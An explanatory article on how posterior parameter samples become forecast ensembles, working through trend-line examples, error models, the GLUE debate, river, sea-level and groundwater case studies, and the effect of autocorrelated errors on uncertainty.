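# Posterior parameter samples as forecast ensembles: how parameter uncertainty becomes predictive spread

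## What a posterior ensemble is and what its spread measures

A forecasting model is a set of equations with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a river model, which turns rainfall into streamflow, the parameters include how much water the soil can hold and how fast the channels drain. Modellers can rarely measure parameters directly, so they infer them from past records, which are usually consistent with more than one set of values. Bayesian fitting gives a probability distribution over these values, whereas ordinary fitting picks the single best value of each parameter. To make a forecast, the modeller draws many complete sets of values from the distribution and runs the model once with each. The collection of runs is a posterior ensemble, and forecasters treat its spread as a measure of uncertainty.

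Hydrologists were early users of posterior parameter distributions. Kuczera (1983), in *Improved parameter inference in catchment models*, derived one for a model of a catchment, the land that drains into a river. Forecasting with many parameter sets became common in the 1990s, after Beven and Binley (1992), in *The future of distributed models*, argued that quite different sets may be equally likely simulators of the same catchment. Their procedure, generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE), is similar to Bayesian fitting but less strict. Lancaster University, Beven's institution, lists models of aphid populations, forest fires and tree death among GLUE's uses. Climate scientists came to use ensembles of parameter sets to project warming, and epidemic modellers came to use them for quantities such as a disease's transmission rate.

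### From past data to a distribution over parameters

A parameter set, θ, is one complete choice of values for all the parameters. In *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008) fitted HYMOD, a river model with five parameters, to five years of daily flow in the Leaf River in Mississippi. Those five years are the training period. For each θ, the model simulates a flow for each day, and that day's residual is the observed flow minus the simulated flow. The residuals are never all zero, because rain and flow measurements contain errors and five parameters cannot reproduce a whole river basin.

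The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution that the modeller gives the parameters before looking at the training data. Vrugt and colleagues, for example, used a flat prior for the basin's maximum water storage, with every value from 1 to 500 millimetres equally probable. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability of the observed record if θ were the right parameter set. To compute it, the modeller has to assume a probability distribution for the residuals, called the error model. The simplest choice is independent normal errors with mean zero and a constant standard deviation σ. The likelihood of θ is then proportional to exp(−SSR(θ) / (2σ²)), where SSR(θ) is the sum of the squared residuals.

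Bayes' theorem combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter sets after the modeller has taken the data into account:

p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

The denominator is the same for every θ, so it only rescales the result, and the parameters can be inferred without it (Massoud, 2017, *Predictive Modeling of Environmental Systems*). This saves a lot of computation, because the denominator is an integral over every possible parameter set. Under a flat prior, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. A parameter set whose sum of squared residuals exceeds the best one's by 2σ² has about 37 per cent of the best one's posterior density.

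### A trend line, worked by hand

A straight-line trend is simple enough to show all of this without a computer. Take a quantity that someone has measured once a year for 30 years, and suppose that

y(t) = a + b t + error

Time t is measured in years from the middle of the record and runs from −14.5 to 14.5 in steps of one. The parameter a is the level at mid-record, and b is the slope per year. The errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and both parameters have flat priors. Each parameter set (a, b) defines one line.

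Let â and b̂ be the least-squares estimates, the values that make the sum of squared residuals smallest. Because the times add up to zero, that sum separates neatly for any other line:

SSR(a, b) = SSR(â, b̂) + 30 (a − â)² + 2247.5 (b − b̂)²

With this likelihood, the posterior distributions of the level a and the slope b are independent and normal, centred on â and b̂. The standard deviation of the level is 1/√30, about 0.18, where 30 is the number of observations. The standard deviation of the slope is 1/√2247.5, about 0.021 per year, where 2247.5 is the sum of the squared times. If the best-fitting slope were 0.05 per year, 95 per cent of the slopes in a large posterior sample would lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.09.

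A general formula in Massoud's thesis gives the same numbers. The covariance matrix of the parameters is σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, where J holds the sensitivity of each model output to each parameter. For the trend, J has a column of ones and a column of times. The formula is exact for models whose output is linear in the parameters, such as the trend. For most river, climate and epidemic models it is an approximation, and when the approximation is poor, as it sometimes is, modellers have to sample the posterior numerically.

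### From parameter sets to a forecast

What a forecaster wants is the predictive distribution, the probability distribution of an observation that nobody has made yet. It is an integral over the posterior:

p(y_new | data) = ∫ p(y_new | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

In the integral, p(y_new | θ) is the distribution the new observation would have if θ were right, including its random error, and it is weighted by the posterior probability of θ. Outside textbook cases the integral has no closed-form solution, but random draws approximate it well. *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, part of the documentation for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes how to do this by drawing M parameter sets θ(1), …, θ(M) from the posterior and averaging p(y_new | θ(m)) over them. The average needs no extra weights because more probable parameter sets already appear more often among the draws.

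In practice forecasters seldom compute the average of densities. They simulate. For the trend, the forecast for the first year after the record (t = 15.5) goes like this:

1. Draw a level a and a slope b from their posterior distributions.
2. Run the model, which here means computing a + 15.5 b.
3. Add a random error with a standard deviation of 1.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.

The simulated values are a sample from the predictive distribution, so most questions about the forecast can be answered by counting. For example, the share of simulated values above a threshold estimates the probability that next year's value will exceed it.

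Each pass through the first two steps gives one ensemble member, which is one run of the model with one posterior draw. The third step is easy to leave out, especially with a large model whose runs already look like forecasts. Vrugt and colleagues calculated the range of simulated flow before and after this step. They ran HYMOD once for each posterior draw and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated flow on each day. This range, they wrote, "only includes the effect of parameter uncertainty". They then added a random residual to every run and took the percentiles again.

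### What the members' spread leaves out

A standard identity, the law of total variance, gives the size of the difference between the two ranges:

Var(y_new | data) = Var[ E(y_new | θ) ] + E[ Var(y_new | θ) ]

Total predictive variance is the sum of two terms, whose outer variance and outer average are taken over the posterior. The term Var[ E(y_new | θ) ] is the variance of the members' means, or the parametric spread. The term E[ Var(y_new | θ) ] is the average variance of the errors around each member.

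For the trend in the first year after the record, the parametric variance is 1/30 + 15.5²/2247.5, or about 0.14. The error variance is 1, so the total is 1.14, and the spread of the members accounts for about 12 per cent of it. A 95 per cent band from the members alone would extend 0.73 either side of the central forecast, while the full predictive band extends 2.09. Used as a forecast of next year's observation, the narrow band would contain it about half the time, even though every assumption in the example is true.

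More data would make the mismatch worse. *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) works through the simplest case, n independent observations of a single unknown mean. The predictive variance is σ₀² + σ₀²τ₀²/(σ₀² + nτ₀²), where σ₀² is the error variance and τ₀² is the prior variance. The second term comes from not knowing the mean and shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the first doesn't change. With a flat prior, n = 30 and σ₀ = 1, the second term is 1/30, the same as the mid-record variance of the trend line. With enough data, the members of a posterior ensemble converge on a single run, but the outcomes still scatter around it as widely as before.

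River models are often close to that limit. On the Leaf River, Vrugt and colleagues found that parameter uncertainty was a small part of the total except during certain storms after the training period. Kavetski, McInerney and colleagues report in *Recent learnings towards achieving high quality probabilistic predictions in practical applications* that when a model has few parameters and is calibrated on several years of daily flow, ignoring parameter uncertainty often has a very minor effect on the predictions. A modeller can then keep the best parameter set, add a good error model, and skip the sampling. This is sensible advice in that case, but it carries over badly to short records, models with many parameters, and forecasts far outside the conditions of the training period. It also depends on the posterior being as narrow as the fit makes it look.

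GLUE, by contrast, represents all the error through the spread of the parameters. The modeller draws parameter sets from the prior, scores each on how closely it fits the record, discards those below a cutoff, and weights the remaining runs by their scores. Vrugt and colleagues tried this on the same river with 100,000 sets and kept the best 1 per cent. The surviving sets covered almost the whole prior range of every parameter, whereas the formal posterior confined each parameter to a small part of its range. Yet the two methods produced very similar bands for total streamflow uncertainty. The formal method added an explicit error term to its narrow ensemble, while GLUE's parameter spread already included the errors.

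Readers can interpret the width of an ensemble of parameter sets only if they know how the modeller chose the sets. Defenders of GLUE argue that real residuals seldom follow simple error models, and that a formal posterior built on one will be overconfident. Critics object that GLUE's cutoff is arbitrary and that its usual scores ignore the number of measurements. Both sides' complaints are fair, but the formal posterior has a clear advantage in interpretation, because its parametric spread measures one identifiable quantity, the uncertainty about the parameters given the model and the error model.

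Several other sources of uncertainty lie outside that definition:

- The initial state is the condition from which a run starts, such as the water already in the soil, and errors in it fade with time in a river basin but grow in a chaotic system like the atmosphere.
- Inputs such as rainfall contain measurement errors in the training period and are usually forecasts themselves afterwards.
- Model structure is the choice of equations, and a mistake there, which statisticians call model discrepancy, survives even the best choice of parameters.

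A modeller can include some of this uncertainty in the posterior by representing it with parameters. Vrugt and colleagues did this for rainfall by estimating a separate multiplier for each of 57 storms on the Leaf River. Without such parameters, all members share the same starting state, inputs and equations, so their spread does not reflect errors in any of them.

### Other kinds of ensemble

Forecasters also use the word ensemble for collections of runs that have little to do with a posterior. The IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes three common types, including initial-condition and multi-model ensembles. An initial-condition ensemble runs one model repeatedly with tiny changes to the starting state, so its members diverge through the system's internal variability. A multi-model ensemble combines models from different research groups, and its spread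 mixes differences in equations, parameters and internal variability. Those models are not a random sample from a probability distribution, so the share of them that agree on a result is not straightforwardly a probability.

The perturbed physics ensemble, also known as a perturbed parameter ensemble, is the type most similar to a posterior ensemble, since both run one model with many parameter sets. They differ in how the sets are chosen. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) describes how climate modellers vary many parameters at once to explore a large range of plausible behaviour, then use the runs to find which values perform best. A perturbed physics ensemble can therefore include parameter sets that fit the observations badly.

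A perturbed ensemble can become something like a posterior one if the modeller filters it against data. Simple climate models such as FaIR suit this because they take little compute to run and their parameters can be tuned to produce a wide variety of temperature responses (Smith, Cummins and colleagues, *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, 2024). The *FaIR v1.6.2 calibrated and constrained parameter set* (2021), made for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, began as a million parameter sets from a prior. Only 2,237 were kept, because they met constraints including the observed warming since 1850 and the observed rise in ocean heat since 1971. After this filtering, the spread of the runs reflected the parameter sets consistent with the observations instead of the whole prior.

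These types of ensemble can also be combined by running a small initial-condition ensemble for each parameter set. The variance then splits as before, with internal variability in place of the random errors.

### Two assumptions behind the numbers

The standard deviations in the trend example, 0.18 for the level and 0.021 per year for the slope, depend on the 30 errors being independent. Real residuals are often correlated. On the Leaf River, Vrugt and colleagues estimated the correlation between one day's residual and the next at 0.76 to 0.85. With errors this correlated, 30 observations carry less information than 30 independent ones, and a posterior computed as if they were independent is too narrow.

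The forecast also depends on stationarity, which Massoud calls "constancy", meaning that the parameters and error statistics of the training period still hold in the forecast period. If the true trend bent upwards in year 31, nearly every line in the ensemble would soon be too low, but the bend would not change the spread among the lines.

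## Choosing the error model that sets how wide the posterior is

The slope of the trend line had a posterior standard deviation of 0.021 per year. This value depends on the sum of squared times, 2247.5, which follows from the straight-line model and the observation dates, and on the error model, which assumed independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in every year. If the modeller had assumed a standard deviation of 2, the same 30 values would have given the slope a posterior standard deviation of 0.042. In larger models too, the equations determine which parameters the data can constrain, and the error model largely determines how tightly.

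### The 1/√n rule

Suppose an observer had read the quantity every quarter instead of every year, over the same 30 years. For n evenly spaced readings over L years, the sum of squared times is close to nL²/12, so the slope's standard deviation is close to

sd(b) = (σ/L) √(12/n)

The slope's standard deviation is 0.021 with 30 yearly readings and 0.0105 with 120 quarterly readings, so four times as much data halves it. The level's standard deviation follows the same 1/√n rule and falls from 0.18 to 0.09. Monthly readings would reduce the slope's standard deviation to 0.006, and daily readings to 0.0011. Extending the record helps more than taking readings more often, because the formula also includes the record length L. For the slope, 60 readings spread over 60 years would give 0.0075, compared with 0.015 for 60 readings within 30 years.

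The figure for daily readings is hard to believe. Reading the gauge every morning does not make the estimate of a 30-year trend nineteen times more precise, because whatever pushed the reading up on Monday is probably still there on Tuesday. The formula does not account for this because it treats the errors in the readings as independent.

With long daily records, the rule heavily penalises parameter sets that fit only slightly worse than the best one. If a set's mean squared residual is 1 per cent above that of the best set, then with independent normal errors and a flat prior, its posterior density relative to the best set's is about exp(−n × 0.01/2). For 30 observations that is 86 per cent, so the two sets are almost equally credible. For the five years of daily flow in the Leaf River study (1,826 observations), it is about one nine-thousandth. A posterior sample of ordinary size would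 almost never include the slightly worse set, even though a hydrologist would struggle to tell by eye which of the two simulated flow records was better.

Such sharp discrimination is justified if all 1,826 residuals are independent draws from the distribution the modeller specified. Errors that persist from day to day violate this assumption most seriously. Errors whose typical size varies or whose distribution has an unusual shape also matter, and modellers have several ways to describe them.

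### Errors that differ in size and shape

Constant variance is the natural starting point. It adds one parameter, σ, and makes the most probable parameter set the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which most calibration software already minimizes. It suits a quantity that varies over a narrow range and is measured the same way throughout.

A Gaussian error model with a constant σ suits river flow poorly, because model errors are much larger in floods than at low flow. Suppose the errors are about 10 per cent of the flow. On a day with 20 cubic metres per second the error is about 2, and on a flood day with 400 it is about 40. The flood day then adds as much to the sum of squared residuals as 400 ordinary days. The parameters are therefore fitted mostly to a few floods, and the single σ is too large for dry days and too small for wet ones. Forecast bands built from this σ can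 extend below zero flow in a drought and still miss the peak of a flood.

One remedy is to let the standard deviation grow with the predicted value, for example σ(t) = c × q(t), where q(t) is the simulated flow. Statisticians call this weighted least squares. The likelihood of each observation is then proportional to

(1/σ(t)) exp(−e(t)² / (2σ(t)²))

where e(t) is the residual. With constant variance, a modeller comparing parameter sets at a fixed σ can drop the factor 1/σ. Here it has to stay, because σ(t) changes with the parameters. Without the factor, parameter sets that simulate too much water would score well simply because they make every error look small in proportion.

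Another remedy is to transform both the observed and simulated values and assume constant variance on the new scale. The usual choice is the Box–Cox transformation, z(q) = (q^λ − 1)/λ, which becomes log q when λ = 0. On the original scale, the typical error then grows roughly as q^(1 − λ). When the flow rises a hundredfold, the typical error rises about a hundredfold with λ = 0, fortyfold with λ = 0.2, tenfold with λ = 0.5, and not at all with λ = 1.

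Taking the logarithm assumes that errors multiply the flow instead of adding to it. It also gives the forecast a long upper tail, as real floods have, which is why Kavetski and colleagues prefer it to weighted least squares, whose normal errors are symmetrical. It works poorly for rivers that nearly dry up. A simulated flow of 0.01 against an observed 0.001 produces the same logarithmic residual as a simulated 1,000 against an observed 100, so trivial errors on dry days can dominate the fit. Kavetski and colleagues recommend λ = 0.2 for most rivers, or 0.5 when high flows matter most. Vrugt and colleagues used 0.3 on the Leaf River.

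Residuals sometimes remain skewed or contain too many extreme values even after this treatment. Schoups and Vrugt (2010), in *A formal likelihood function for parameter and predictive inference of hydrologic models*, built a likelihood with parameters for skewness and tail weight, which the modeller estimates along with those of the river model.

Heavy-tailed error distributions are attractive mainly because outliers affect the fit less. Under a normal distribution, a residual of five standard deviations has a density about 270,000 times lower than a residual of zero. Under a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the density is only about 1,200 times lower for the same standard deviation. A single storm that the rain gauges missed can therefore pull the parameters a long way if the modeller assumes normal errors, but much less with Laplace errors.

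This tolerance can also make the posterior narrower. If errors really follow a Laplace distribution, most of them are smaller than normal errors of the same variance would be, so the small residuals carry more information. In a long record, the parameters' standard deviations are smaller than under a normal error model by a factor of √2. The standard deviation of the quarterly trend's slope would fall from 0.0105 to about 0.0075 with the same line, data and error variance.

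Some records come with a published error for each value, usually larger in the early years, when instruments were fewer and cruder. The modeller can put these known variances into the likelihood so that poor observations count for less. Suppose the first 15 years of the yearly trend had errors with a standard deviation of 2 and the last 15 had errors with a standard deviation of 1. A modeller who assumed 1 throughout would report a standard deviation of 0.021 for the slope, when that estimate's true standard deviation is 0.033. Weighting each year correctly gives 0.031. The weighting mainly corrects the reported width and improves the estimate only slightly.

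These error models all have their own parameters, such as σ, c or λ. A full Bayesian fit estimates at least some of them together with the forecasting model's parameters. Kavetski and colleagues instead advise practitioners to fit the river model first, using an ordinary goodness-of-fit measure, and then estimate the error parameters from that fit's residuals. This approach is simpler and avoids numerical problems, but it produces no posterior for the river model's parameters, so the error model affects only the forecast band around a single run.

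The fitting stage and the error stage also have to match. Fitting on untransformed flows and then adding Box–Cox errors gives strongly biased forecasts unless the modeller lets the average error vary with the simulated flow. Kavetski and colleagues report that this correction worked across 54 catchments and many fitting measures.

### What the prior does when data are few

In all of these examples the prior was flat, which is harmless when there are plenty of data. To see how it behaves otherwise, suppose the modeller believes before seeing any data that the trend's slope is close to zero, and expresses this as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 per year. For normal distributions the precisions (one over the variance) simply add up:

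1/var(posterior) = 1/var(prior) + (sum of squared times)/σ²

Three yearly readings contribute a precision of 2 against the prior's 100, so the data barely narrow the prior, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.099. Ten readings contribute 82.5, roughly as much as the prior, and the standard deviation falls to 0.074. Thirty readings contribute 2247.5, and the standard deviation is again 0.021, whatever the modeller believed beforehand. A posterior ensemble made from a short record is therefore largely a sample of the modeller's prior opinions. That can be good if the opinions come from measurements on similar systems, but the forecaster should then be able to defend them.

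Flat priors also involve assumptions, because they have limits. If the data constrain a parameter weakly, the posterior spreads out to a limit, which then determines its width. This can happen even with a long record if the parameter affects the output only in rare conditions or is hard to distinguish from another parameter.

### Scoring runs without an error distribution

Every choice so far requires the modeller to specify a probability distribution for the residuals. Users of GLUE, Beven and Binley's scoring procedure, don't specify one, because the bias, variance and correlation of a river model's errors may all change with the weather.

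The usual score is the inverse of the residuals' variance, raised to a power T that the modeller chooses, most often 1. This is closer to the formal likelihood than it looks. If the errors are independent and normal and σ is unknown, averaging the likelihood over σ with the standard uninformative prior leaves

p(data | θ) ∝ SSR(θ)^(−n/2)

where SSR(θ) is again the sum of squared residuals. That is GLUE's usual score with T = n/2. For the Leaf River's 1,826 days the formal exponent would be 913, and GLUE users set it to 1. A parameter set with a mean squared residual 1 per cent above the best one's gets 99 per cent of the best set's weight in GLUE, and the same 99 per cent whether the record lasts a month or a century. The 1/√n rule is gone. What narrows the ensemble instead is mainly the modeller's cutoff.

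Statisticians objected to this on principle. Mantovan and Todini argued in 2006 that GLUE is incoherent, and Martina and Mantovan (2007) summarised the complaint as a failure to extract information efficiently from observations. With a formal likelihood and independent errors, fitting ten years of data at once gives the same posterior as fitting one year at a time and updating after each, because the likelihoods multiply. GLUE's weights can depend on how the modeller divides the record. With T = 1, a parameter set that is 1 per cent worse in every year gets a relative weight of 0.99 from the single fit but about 0.90 (0.99 to the tenth power) from the yearly updates.

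*Appraisal of the Generalized Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE) Method* (2008) made the same criticism using a linear rainfall–runoff model, for which accepted statistical methods give the correct intervals. It concluded that GLUE generally fails to reproduce these intervals, both for the uncertainty in the model's predictions and for the difference between predictions and future observations.

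Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, replied that formal Bayesian fitting is a special case of GLUE for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. The two methods do match when the exponent is n/2 and the modeller keeps every run. They made a stronger argument by slightly changing the critics' own hypothetical example, so that the assumed error model was wrong and the rainfall and the model contained errors. The formal method then produced well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions. They concluded that a modeller who chooses a simple formal likelihood for such a system may be the one making an incoherent choice.

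This is a serious objection to the nine-thousandth calculated above, which is not credible for a real river, but it does little to justify T = 1. The right exponent for a correlated and imperfect record probably lies between 1 and n/2, and GLUE has no rule for finding it. Beven and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they say it is hard to choose a method on reasoned grounds because hydrologists do not understand how much information real data contain.

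The comparison by Vrugt and colleagues helps show how much the dispute matters in practice. They found "very similar" uncertainty on both the Leaf River and a second American river, the French Broad. They also counted how many observed flows fell inside each method's 95 per cent band and measured the band's average width, in the training period and in the five years after it.

| River and period | Formal: flows inside band | Formal: band width (m³/s) | GLUE: flows inside band | GLUE: band width (m³/s) |
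|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, training | 94.2% | 18.2 | 76.9% | 20.6 |
| Leaf, later years | 92.2% | 30.3 | 72.1% | 30.9 |
| French Broad, training | 94.8% | 15.9 | 88.4% | 17.1 |
| French Broad, later years | 93.2% | 18.4 | 88.8% | 22.8 |

"Very similar" fairly describes the widths but overstates the similarity of everything else. GLUE's bands were wider in all four cases and still missed more observations, so the extra width must have been on days that didn't need it. On the Leaf River, the bands fell far below the observed flow in three storms of the later period.

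Besides using a different scoring rule, the formal fit had 57 storm multipliers on the Leaf River (59 on the French Broad) and a term for correlated residuals, whereas GLUE used the gauge rainfall uncorrected. A large part of the formal fit's advantage in storms may come from the corrected rainfall. Vrugt and colleagues also note that GLUE with a formal likelihood generally gives much the same answer as their own method, which suggests that the argument is about the scores and cutoffs and has little to do with how GLUE draws its parameter sets. GLUE's practical advantage is that it needed a twentieth as many model runs as the formal fit.

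### One sea-level record, fitted three ways

A river forecaster who chooses a poor error model will find out within a few seasons. Someone projecting sea level to 2100 will not, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Ruckert, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of time-varying observation errors on semi-empirical sea-level projections*, measured this by fitting one simple model to one record in three ways. In the model, the rate at which the global sea level H rises depends on the global temperature T:

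dH/dt = α (T − T₀) + b dT/dt

Here α is the sensitivity of the rate to temperature, T₀ is a reference temperature at which this long-term contribution is zero, and b allows for a rapid response to warming. The starting level in 1880 was a fourth unknown. Ruckert and colleagues trained the model on yearly averages from 1880 to 2002, reconstructed from tide gauges, with published errors that generally shrink over time. For the projections, they used temperatures from a climate model run under a high-emissions scenario.

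In all three fits the residual was the sum of a measurement error and a slowly varying part, in which each year's value is ρ times the previous year's plus a new random shock. The fits differed in how they handled the pieces:

| Fit | Measurement errors | Coefficient ρ | Priors | 90% range for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | equal in all years | fixed at its best estimate | none | 0.23–0.33 m |
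| Bayesian, equal errors | equal in all years | uncertain | flat | 0.19–0.32 m |
| Bayesian, unequal errors | published yearly values | uncertain | flat | 0.14–0.35 m |

The bootstrap is a non-Bayesian way to produce an ensemble. Ruckert and colleagues found the best-fitting curve. They then generated artificial residuals with the same variance and autocorrelation as the real ones, added them to the curve, and refitted the model to the result, repeating these steps 20,000 times. The refitted parameter sets serve the same purpose as posterior draws.

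Over the training period, the three fits gave similar reconstructions of past sea level, and the share of observations inside their intervals differed from the stated probability by only 2 to 7 percentage points on average. But by 2050, the 90 per cent range of the projections was twice as wide with unequal errors as with the bootstrap. The level with a 1 per cent chance of being reached or exceeded, which matters for sea wall design, rose from 0.35 to 0.46 metres above the 1980–2000 average for 2050, and from 1.07 to 1.49 metres for 2100. Changing only the error model and the fitting method caused the 40 per cent increase for 2100.

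The pattern also held with other sea-level models. With an older version that has no rapid-response term, the 1 per cent level for 2100 was 1.04 metres with the bootstrap and 1.37 metres with unequal errors. A third model, in which the sea gradually approaches an equilibrium level, gave an increase of about 24 per cent. Ruckert and colleagues also tried four emissions scenarios with the older version, and the unequal-error fit produced the highest 1 per cent level under each.

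The older version's parameters show that the planning level can rise while the central estimate falls. Switching from the bootstrap to unequal errors lowered the median of the sensitivity α from 0.30 to 0.20 centimetres per year per degree but raised its 99th percentile from 0.39 to 0.55. A forecaster who compared only the medians would have concluded that treating the errors better made the outlook milder.

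Since all three fits allow for autocorrelation, the gap must come from their other differences. The equal-error Bayesian fit differs from the bootstrap in treating ρ as uncertain rather than fixed, using priors, and assuming normal errors rather than minimising absolute residuals, so comparing the two does not isolate any one cause. Ruckert and colleagues tested the treatment of ρ separately, on 200 artificial observations scattered around a straight line. Fixing ρ at its most likely value made the parameter distributions too narrow, though less so than ignoring the correlation.

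The step to unequal errors made a larger difference to the 2050 range. In the older version of the model, the most probable value of ρ rose from 0.70 to 0.99, the upper limit of its prior. This is probably because measurement noise, which Ruckert and colleagues treated as independent from year to year, dilutes the correlation between successive residuals. Once the likelihood accounts for that noise separately, the remaining error is much smoother. With ρ close to 1, sea level can stray from the model's curve for decades, so many more values of α are compatible with the record. Capping ρ at 0.9 would probably have lowered the 1 per cent level for 2100.

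Ruckert and colleagues argue for the unequal-error fit because it uses known properties of the observations, and they regard the simpler fits as overconfident. They are surely right to include the measurement errors, since published values exist and ignoring them has no justification. But that doesn't make 1.49 metres a well-determined number. The training period gives no reason to prefer one fit over another, and all three fits' intervals above the 90 per cent level tended to be too wide in that period. When Ruckert and colleagues varied the number of artificial observations from 2 to 200, small samples produced the same excess width in the tails, and they concluded that the sea-level record is too short to settle low-probability outcomes reliably. The 42-centimetre difference between the two planning levels depends heavily on ρ, a coefficient that 120 years of data barely constrain.

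## Allowing for errors that depend on one another

In most forecasting models, as in the sea-level fits, part of each error carries over into the next. Ignoring this often makes a posterior too narrow by a factor of two, and sometimes by far more.

### Why errors persist

If a storm misses every rain gauge in a river basin, the model's soil stays drier than the real soil, and the simulated flow is too low from that day until later weather wipes out the difference. Ammann, Fenicia and Reichert (2019) point out in *A likelihood framework for deterministic hydrological models* that a missed storm can affect the residuals for several days. Mistakes in the equations have a similar effect. If a model drains its basin too quickly, its flow will be too high after each storm and then too low for weeks.

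Persistent errors can also come from the system itself. Winds and currents raise or lower sea level for months or years, and a model driven only by global temperature does not include them. Data processing can be another source. Consecutive values in a seven-day moving average of epidemic cases share six of their seven days, so they have most of their error in common.

An error model with independent errors multiplies one likelihood factor per observation. If every reading in the 30-year trend record were entered twice, the sum of squared times would double to 4495 and the slope's standard deviation would fall from 0.021 to 0.015, without any new measurements. Correlated residuals partly repeat one another, so multiplying their likelihood factors as if they were independent counts the shared information more than once.

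### The first-order autoregressive model

The usual remedy is the model that described the slowly varying part of the sea-level errors, known as the first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1). For the residuals e(t) it is

e(t) = ρ e(t−1) + z(t)

The new part, z(t), is called the innovation. The innovations are independent, with variance σ²(1 − ρ²), which keeps the variance of the residuals at σ². Two residuals k steps apart have a correlation of ρ^k. If ρ is 0.7 from year to year, the correlation is 0.49 after two years, 0.17 after five and 0.03 after ten.

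The likelihood then needs only a small change. Evin, Kavetski and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls and improvements in the joint inference of heteroscedasticity and autocorrelation*, set it out for river models. When the errors have constant variance, it is

p(data | θ, σ, ρ) = N(e(1); 0, σ²) × ∏ N(e(t) − ρ e(t−1); 0, σ²(1 − ρ²))

where N(x; m, v) is the normal density at x with mean m and variance v, and the product runs from the second observation to the last. Each observation now contributes only what the one before it did not already imply.

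A rule of thumb gives the size of the correction. For estimating an average, n correlated readings are worth about

n_eff = n (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones, a figure known as the effective number of observations. With n = 30 and ρ = 0.7 it is 5.3. The approximation is best when the record is much longer than the memory of the errors, which is not quite true here. The full AR(1) likelihood gives the trend's level a standard deviation of 0.40, as if there were six independent readings, where the independent-error model gave 0.18. The slope's standard deviation is 0.041 instead of 0.021.

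With a best estimate of 0.05 per year, 95 per cent of the slopes now lie between −0.03 and 0.13 instead of 0.01 and 0.09, so the ensemble includes both rising and falling trends.

The same rule raises the relative posterior density of a Leaf River parameter set that fits 1 per cent worse than the best one. At a ρ of 0.8, which is within the range estimated for that river, the 1,826 days carry as much information as about 200 independent ones. The set's posterior density is then about 36 per cent of the best set's, instead of one nine-thousandth. The equivalent exponent for the sum of squared residuals is roughly 100, between GLUE's 1 and the formal likelihood's 913.

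### More readings or more years

The correlation ρ between readings depends on the time between them. A natural model is ρ = exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the interval between readings and τ is the memory time of the errors. If yearly readings have ρ = 0.7, then τ is 2.8 years and quarterly readings have ρ = 0.7^(1/4), or 0.915. The slope's standard deviation then depends on the sampling as follows.

| Readings of the trend | Slope's standard deviation, independent errors | Slope's standard deviation, correlated errors |
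|---|---|---|
| Yearly for 30 years | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| Quarterly for 30 years | 0.0105 | 0.039 |
| Daily for 30 years | 0.0011 | 0.039 |
| Yearly for 60 years | 0.0075 | 0.016 |

Taking readings quarterly instead of yearly barely reduces the slope's standard deviation, and going from quarterly to daily has no visible effect. Another 30 years of yearly readings, however, cuts the standard deviation by more than half. With daily readings, the independent-error model understates the slope's uncertainty by a factor of 35.

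van der Spek and Bakker (2017), in *The influence of the length of the calibration period and observation frequency*, found the same pattern in groundwater. Their model simulates the water level in a well from past rainfall and evaporation, and describes the remaining errors with the exponential memory above. They first generated 30 years of artificial daily levels with known parameters, and then fitted the model to the first 5, 10, 20 or 30 years, sampled every 1, 15, 30 or 90 days.

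Five years of daily readings gave prediction intervals about twice as wide as ten years of monthly readings, even though there were 15 times as many daily readings. The effective number of observations helps explain this. The artificial errors had a τ of 50 days, so by the rule of thumb the five years of daily readings are equivalent to about 18 independent readings, and the ten years of monthly readings to about 36.

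They then used real measurements, taken about twice a month, from 18 wells in the Netherlands. They expressed the widths of the 95 per cent parametric and prediction intervals as fractions of each well's normal range of water levels.

| Training data | Average parametric interval | Average prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, two readings a month | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 20 years, one reading a month | 0.15 | 0.54 |
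| 20 years, one reading every three months | 0.21 | 0.59 |

A third as many readings, spread over twice as long, did better on both measures. In the artificial data, the length of record needed depended mainly on how quickly errors faded. Five years was usually enough when errors faded by 90 per cent within 23 days, but when they took 576 days, the intervals were still shrinking between 20 and 30 years. How quickly the groundwater responded to rain mattered much less, although hydrologists often assume that it sets the required length.

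An older reading is more useful than an extra recent one only if the system still behaves as it did then, which limits the advice to prefer long records. Van der Spek and Bakker left out wells with a trend or a sudden shift in their levels, and they note that such changes become more likely the longer the record.

### Running totals of epidemic cases

Epidemic modellers sometimes create strongly dependent errors by fitting their models to the running total of cases. If the weekly counts have independent errors, the error in each total is the sum of all the weekly errors so far. When the weekly errors have equal variance, the errors in the totals for weeks 20 and 21 have a correlation of √(20/21), or about 0.98.

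King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the consequences using simulated outbreaks whose true parameters they knew. They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise. Each covered 39 weeks of an Ebola-like epidemic in a population the size of Guinea's, in a model where chance affects who infects whom. The basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, was 1.4, and the simulated health authorities recorded a fifth of infections on average.

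They then fitted a deterministic version of the model, in which each parameter set gives a single epidemic curve, separately to the weekly counts and to the running totals of every outbreak. Both fits gave estimates of R₀ that were about right on average, because R₀ sets the growth rate of both series early in an outbreak. But the 99 per cent intervals for R₀ were far narrower with the totals and contained the true value only about 25 per cent of the time. When they repeated the experiment with ordinary least squares, a common method in practice, the intervals were again much too narrow.

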